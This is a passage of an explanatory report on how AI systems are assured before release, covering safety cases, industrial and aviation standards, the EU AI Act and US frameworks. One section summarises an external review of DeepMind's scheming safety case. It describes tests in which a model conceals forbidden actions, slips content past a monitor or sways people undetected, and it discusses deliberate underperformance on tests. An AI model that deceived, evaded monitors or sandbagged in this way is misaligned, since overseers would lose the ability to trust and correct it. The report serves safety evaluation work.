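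This structure comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers design a system to a precise specification and its behaviour changes little after approval. Lee and colleagues explain that the structure suits AI less well. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, testers often lack a known right answer, and the user may have no control over a supplier's updates to the model. An assurance case for the loan system therefore needs revising whenever the model changes or someone finds a new kind of failure.

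### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers looked for weaknesses in the case. They each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work combined.

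The case claimed that the model could not cause severe harm in its intended use, even if it had harmful aims. The argument had two parts:

- To cause severe harm, the model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning enough understanding of its own circumstances to exploit them.
- Tests showed that the model did not have both.

DeepMind didn't define severe harm exactly, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by Google DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They couldn't judge how much damage the model might do without knowing who would use it, with which tools and under whose supervision.

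The reviewers then challenged the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from causing such harm. The reviewers cited a faulty software update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024, which disrupted 8.5 million computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold, and both events were accidents. But the CrowdStrike outage shows that one change by someone with privileged access can get past ordinary controls and cause severe harm.

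The tests also covered less than you would expect from their number. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were essentially the same, checking whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. One asked the model to carry out a forbidden action and conceal it, and the other asked it to get prohibited content past a monitor. A third was weak evidence against the claim, because models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

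DeepMind had mostly tested the model in isolation. The reviewers described a realistic deployed system with 11 components, including the model, memory, tools, monitors and human supervisors. In such a system, stored notes could give the model knowledge it lacked in a single test session, and a series of harmless-looking actions could add up to a harmful one. The reviewers concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked the skills tested, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in use.

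Better tests would not have removed all of their objections. They gave several reasons why tests of behaviour can't justify a high-stakes decision on their own when nobody understands the model's internals:

- Systems that could cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and no known method can demonstrate such low rates through black-box testing alone.
- A model that doesn't perform an action in a test may be unable to do it, or may have held back. DeepMind acknowledged that deliberate underperformance was possible but offered no way to rule it out.
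- A model that became stealthy enough would pass the very tests meant to detect stealth.
- A result for one version doesn't automatically apply to the next, so outsiders also need evidence about how the company controls updates and responds to problems.

The point about failure rates uses the same reasoning that Butler and Finelli applied to aircraft software. Other safety-critical industries therefore combine tests with design analysis, experience from use, and checks on the organisation. Robin Bloomfield helped develop the assurance framework the reviewers used and co-wrote earlier work they cite on the limits of testing, so their position is not entirely independent of their method. Their objections to the narrow tests and undefined terms don't depend on that framework.

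They also judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as exploratory research. Their criticism would be less damaging if it was exploratory research.

The reviewers praised the case for making a clear central claim that did not require proving that the model had no harmful aims, which would have been harder. They called the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them publicly. They also found the case more open than most about its structure, its reliance on tests and its possible defeaters, several of which they raised again. They considered its gaps typical of the field.

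DeepMind clarified the intended claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The published review includes no reply from the company. Barrett and colleagues write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing descriptions of the system and its risks before examining the rest in detail.

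## What standards and laws demand before release

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had to supply their own definition of severe harm because the company had not defined it exactly. Standards and laws can settle such questions in advance by specifying what a maker must claim, what evidence it needs, who checks that evidence and what the maker must do after release.

| Standard, law or agreement | Required claim | Evidence before release | Who checks | After release |
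|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (electronic safety equipment) | Dangerous failures stay below the rate for a chosen level | Hardware failure calculations, plus set development methods and tests for software | An assessor, who must be more independent at higher levels | Failure records, and new checks after changes |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | The software meets its requirements | Reviews, tests and code coverage, with more required where a failure would be worse | The aviation authority or its delegates | Fault reports, and new evidence after changes |
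| ISO 21448 (driver assistance and self-driving) | No unreasonable risk from a vehicle that works as designed | Scenario analysis, and tests against the maker's own target | The maker, unless a regulator or customer requires more | A watch for new hazardous situations |
| UL 4600 (autonomous vehicles and machines) | The product is acceptably safe | A safety case | An independent assessor | Measurements that check the case's assumptions |
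| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The remaining risk is acceptable, and accuracy is appropriate | Risk management, data checks, and tests against thresholds set beforehand | Usually the maker itself | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (organisations that make or use AI) | The organisation manages AI as the standard requires | Policies, risk assessments and records | A certification body | Regular repeat audits |
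| ISO/IEC and NIST guidance on testing AI | None | Suggested methods | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it | Suggested monitoring |
| US change plans for medical AI | The device stays safe and effective after listed changes | A plan with tests and pass marks for each change | The Food and Drug Administration | The maker tests each change under the plan |
| California's SB 53 (most capable models) | The developer follows its own published safety framework | Published summaries of risk assessments | The state, with no compulsory outside audit | Incident reports |
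| EU code of practice (most capable models) | The largest risks are acceptable by the developer's criteria | Model evaluations and a report to the EU's AI Office | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Monitoring and incident reports |
| White House Accord (six companies) | The company's safety controls work | Checks by an internal team | An external auditor and a board committee | Continued oversight by the board committee |

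### Failure rates for safety equipment

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic equipment that protects people, such as a system that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure rises. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which covers a range of failure rates for equipment in continuous use.

| Level | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour | Failure-free hours to show the weaker limit | Failure-free hours to show the stricter limit |
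|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 3 billion |

The hours come from the 3/n bound at 95% confidence, where n counts hours instead of tests. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, uses the weaker limit of each range, while the standard's table, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, uses the stricter one. Even the smaller figure for SIL 4 would take a single machine about 34,000 years to accumulate.

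The lender's 3,000 tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to one in 1,000 applications. At a million applications a year, or about 114 an hour, that could mean 0.11 failures an hour, which is more than 10,000 times the weaker limit for SIL 1. IEC 61508 doesn't cover wrong loan decisions, so this limit doesn't apply to the lender, but the comparison shows roughly how far ordinary test results are from what safety engineering requires.

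Makers of safety equipment don't have to run their software for all those hours. Ladkin points out that the numerical limits apply to complete safety functions, which always include hardware, and to random failures such as a worn-out component. The standard treats software faults as systematic, because the same conditions always produce the same fault. It therefore specifies development methods and tests for software, and these become more demanding at higher levels. The table of hours is in an annex that offers guidance on software with an existing record of use.

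Ladkin doubts that the annex helps non-experts, because such a record is valid evidence only under strict conditions. It must meet the conditions of the 3/n bound and be free of unnoticed influences from the surroundings. In one case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. A long record from places with good reception would not have revealed this dependence.

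### Development evidence in aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level from A to E according to how serious a failure would be, but it sets no failure rate. At level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, developers must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at level D. They must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, have independent staff review much of the work, and reach the strict form of code coverage described earlier.

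According to Daniels and Tudor, the standard states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". It also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability, because the methods available when it was written did not produce trustworthy results.

This kind of work can provide the prior confidence needed for a modest number of passed tests to be convincing. But nobody can trace a language model's individual parameters back to written requirements, so the loan system's supplier could not meet the same objectives with more of the same paperwork.

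Daniels and Tudor report that the EU's aviation safety agency wants protection beyond development evidence where a single mistake could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. The agency promotes the use of different programs written by separate teams, but Daniels and Tudor doubt that this is enough. In a 1986 experiment, separately written programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

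### Standards for self-driving vehicles

A car's camera can work as designed and still fail to distinguish a white truck from the sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards like this, which come from an inadequate design rather than a broken part. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The maker looks for known and unforeseen hazardous situations and tries to reduce them until the remaining risk meets a criterion set beforehand.

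If a maker accepts at most one serious collision of this kind per 10 million kilometres, then by the 3/n rule it would need 30 million representative kilometres without one to show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The standard describes ways to justify such a target, but the maker chooses the number.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, has no numerical target for safety either. Its main author was Philip Koopman, whose objections to bootstrapping appeared earlier. The standard requires a safety case and lists many hazards and weak points that the case must address. The maker must also choose measurements that would reveal a wrong assumption in the case. For example, if the case assumes that the car detects nearly all pedestrians at 50 metres, the maker records how often it detects them only at a shorter distance. Too many late detections show that the assumption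 is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt.

The limits on applicants and weekly errors at which the lender's own claim would expire serve the same purpose.

### The EU AI Act's requirements and dates

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so a supplier that sells the loan system in the EU will have to meet its rules on risk, data, accuracy and monitoring. It doesn't have to yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

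- Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned certain uses of AI.
- Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties of their own. Most of the Act's other rules took effect on 2 August 2026, when enforcement also began.
- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to a list of uses in Annex III, which includes credit assessment.
- From 2 August 2028, they will also apply to AI in products that the EU already regulates, such as toys and lifts.

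The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. The first group of rules would have applied six days later.

Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows the EU's harmonised standards, which would also help suppliers interpret the Act's vague terms. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how a supplier manages quality, and the rest were still in development.

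Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to identify risks, reduce them and test the system before release. Under the amended official text (European Commission, *Article 9*), suppliers must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", though the sentence doesn't specify who decides this. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose.

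The 3,000 clean tests are just enough if the supplier sets its threshold at one failure in 1,000 applications, with 95% confidence. A threshold of one in 100 would require only 300 clean tests, but the system could then fail 10,000 times a year. The article prohibits choosing the threshold after seeing the results, but it contains no figure for deciding which of the two is appropriate for lending.

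Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, quotes Article 10's main requirement for data. Training and testing data must suit the system's purpose and represent well enough the people it will assess. They must also be free of errors and gaps "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the 2026 amendments kept, as *Article 10 Data and data governance* shows. Suppliers must also examine their data for possible biases and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them, in the wording that activemind.legal reproduces. This duty doesn't set a maximum gap between groups.

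The amendments also make it easier for lenders to look for bias themselves. To compare groups, a lender must know who belongs to each, but data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin. A lender that uses a high-risk system may now process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is not obliged to do so.

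Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. The supplier must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which no test before release can establish. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies shortcomings in these requirements and notes that the European Commission still has to develop guidelines on applying them.

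### Who checks a high-risk system

For most uses in Annex III, including credit, the supplier assesses its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires these systems to go through internal control, a procedure with no outside assessor. Under this procedure, described in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the supplier verifies its own quality management, examines its technical documentation and checks that its design process matches that documentation. The supplier is therefore the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though national authorities can investigate later.

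Some biometric systems must pass a stricter review by an outside assessor. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the assessor starts by examining the quality management system and the technical documentation. It can run its own tests if it isn't satisfied with the supplier's, but it may demand access to the trained model only when other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

After release, the supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, use the findings in its risk management, and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, notes an exception for changes that the supplier determined and documented in advance.

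### Certificates for organisations and guidance for testers

Long before December 2027, the lender may come across suppliers that advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certification body checks, for instance, whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrects problems it finds.

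The certificate can be good evidence that someone will respond when the loan system goes wrong, but it doesn't certify the system itself. An auditor could award it without testing the system on any loan applications, and two certified suppliers could sell systems with failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The EU's first harmonised standard for AI has the same limitation because it also concerns the supplier's management.

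Other ISO/IEC documents do cover testing. A 2020 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, discusses the oracle problem for AI and suggests methods such as metamorphic testing. A newer specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), explains how to apply an established series of software-testing standards to AI by identifying a system's risks and choosing tests to match. Testers who follow it will have better reasons for their choice of tests, but they still have to decide how many failures to accept.

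NIST takes a similar approach. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The 2025 outline for a testing standard and the August 2026 draft evaluation framework, mentioned at the start, cover how to plan, carry out and describe evaluations. The lender could use them to write a contract that requires its supplier to report the source of the test files, the oracle and the uncertainty of the result, but the lender would have to set the contract's pass mark itself.

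### Approval of future changes to medical AI

Medical regulators have done more to plan for systems that change. Normally, the maker of a medical device in the United States must ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application.

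Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the model on data from a new kind of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing each change, with the data, methods and pass marks.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

If a retrained model misses a pass mark, the plan doesn't permit its release. A change outside the plan may require a new application.

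A similar plan for the loan system might allow retraining every three months if each new version passes 3,000 fresh test files without a failure and keeps the gap in approval rates between two groups within 5 percentage points. This would be stricter than how the supplier updates described earlier were handled, since those reached users before anyone outside had agreed on a test. But a plan covers only changes the maker controls, so the lender would still need its weekly checks to catch other changes, such as a recession altering who applies.

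The legal standard for the riskiest devices is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, which allows for some harm when the benefits outweigh it. For many less risky devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### Rules for the most capable models

The loan system's supplier probably built it on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The rules for these companies deal mainly with catastrophes, so a company could comply with all of them and still sell a model that misreads payslips.

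California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning certain ways a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe any role outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

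California's law doesn't set a maximum risk or require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

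The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with "systemic risk", its term for the possible large-scale effects of the most capable models, and to include adversarial tests. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must set criteria for acceptable risk, release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and give the AI Office a report explaining why. It must also use independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it can't find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Parliament's timeline, following the code brings no legal presumption of compliance, unlike following a harmonised standard.

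The US government has relied on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). The government did not publish the framework for these reviews, and in September a group of advocates urged it to do so in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what a completed review means.

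On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that each company should have: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

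In December the companies agreed on dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same date. An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has a standard to audit against. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

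Auditors' qualifications are another gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises what the headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so would gain from stricter rules on who may do this work. The question is still reasonable, because one of New York's bias auditors accepted randomly generated scores.

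### The dispute over mandatory testing

One argument for compulsory testing before release is that suppliers can save money and reach the market first by skipping a month of tests, while much of the harm falls on the applicants they wrongly refuse. A law that binds every supplier removes this advantage. It could also give outside evaluators a right to access and enough time, which they now get only if companies agree. Some defects are also much cheaper to repair before a million people have used the system.

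Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only bought time. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to *Trust but Verify*, legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks.

Another objection is that compulsory tests create false confidence. Suppose a law required 3,000 clean tests, and 100 suppliers submitted systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses. About five would pass by luck and carry the same certificate as far better systems. Suppliers would also learn to build for the official test, as Volkswagen did. People who rely on a certificate may then check less themselves. One vendor in New York treated a bias audit with no pass mark as proof that its product was unbiased.

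Supporters of official tests can reply that customers already trust test results, including those that suppliers choose and publish themselves, so abolishing official tests would not end false confidence. They would make the certificate more precise. It could state the failure rate that the tests support, the mix of cases tested, the test date and the kind of attacker considered, and it could expire unless the supplier keeps measuring. A register of every attempt would show which suppliers passed only after repeated failures.

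Critics reply that a precise certificate works for failures that testers can count, such as breaches of a credit policy, but not for the chance that a model will help to cause a catastrophe, because tests alone can't demonstrate rates that low. They argue that a legal threshold for such risks would be arbitrary, and that a vague requirement would bring back the misleading certificate. Supporters see this as a reason to require other evidence as well, as aviation does, and to let outsiders examine the developer's records.

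The objection is strong against a pass mark that customers can mistake for a guarantee, but much weaker against a duty to run tests and publish the results with their limits, because readers can then see how little a clean result covers. New York's experience suggests that this duty achieves little unless an agency identifies who has failed to publish and checks the reports it receives.

### Whether any text requires proof of absence

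A few passages sound absolute. For example, the standard ISO/IEC 25059 defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", according to *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. But this definition doesn't oblige anyone to prove that a product is robust.

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, testing "shall ensure" compliance, but the same article requires systems to be tested against probabilistic thresholds. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to exploit their vulnerabilities. This requirement is unqualified, but the next sentence requires security measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a supplier has grounds to argue that it complied even if an attack succeeded.

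The White House Accord calls on companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It includes no test that could show that a model won't do this, and no penalty if one does.

All the other texts openly accept some remaining risk, as do the Common Criteria, which certify resistance only to attackers up to a stated strength. They differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable. IEC 61508 sets a numerical failure target for each safety integrity level. Aviation authorities require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, which they usually interpret as less than one in a billion flight hours. They set no separate number for the software. The EU AI Act, ISO 21448, SB 53 and the code of practice leave the initial decision to the maker.

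The EU came closest to demanding the impossible in the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. It required remaining risks to be acceptable without mentioning what was reasonable or affordable, which *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called unworkable. The final text limits the duty to risks that a supplier can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing information. The proposal also required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. A lender with a million loan files, some typed in by hand years ago, could never have shown that its data met this standard. Legislators added "to the best extent possible" before the Act became law.
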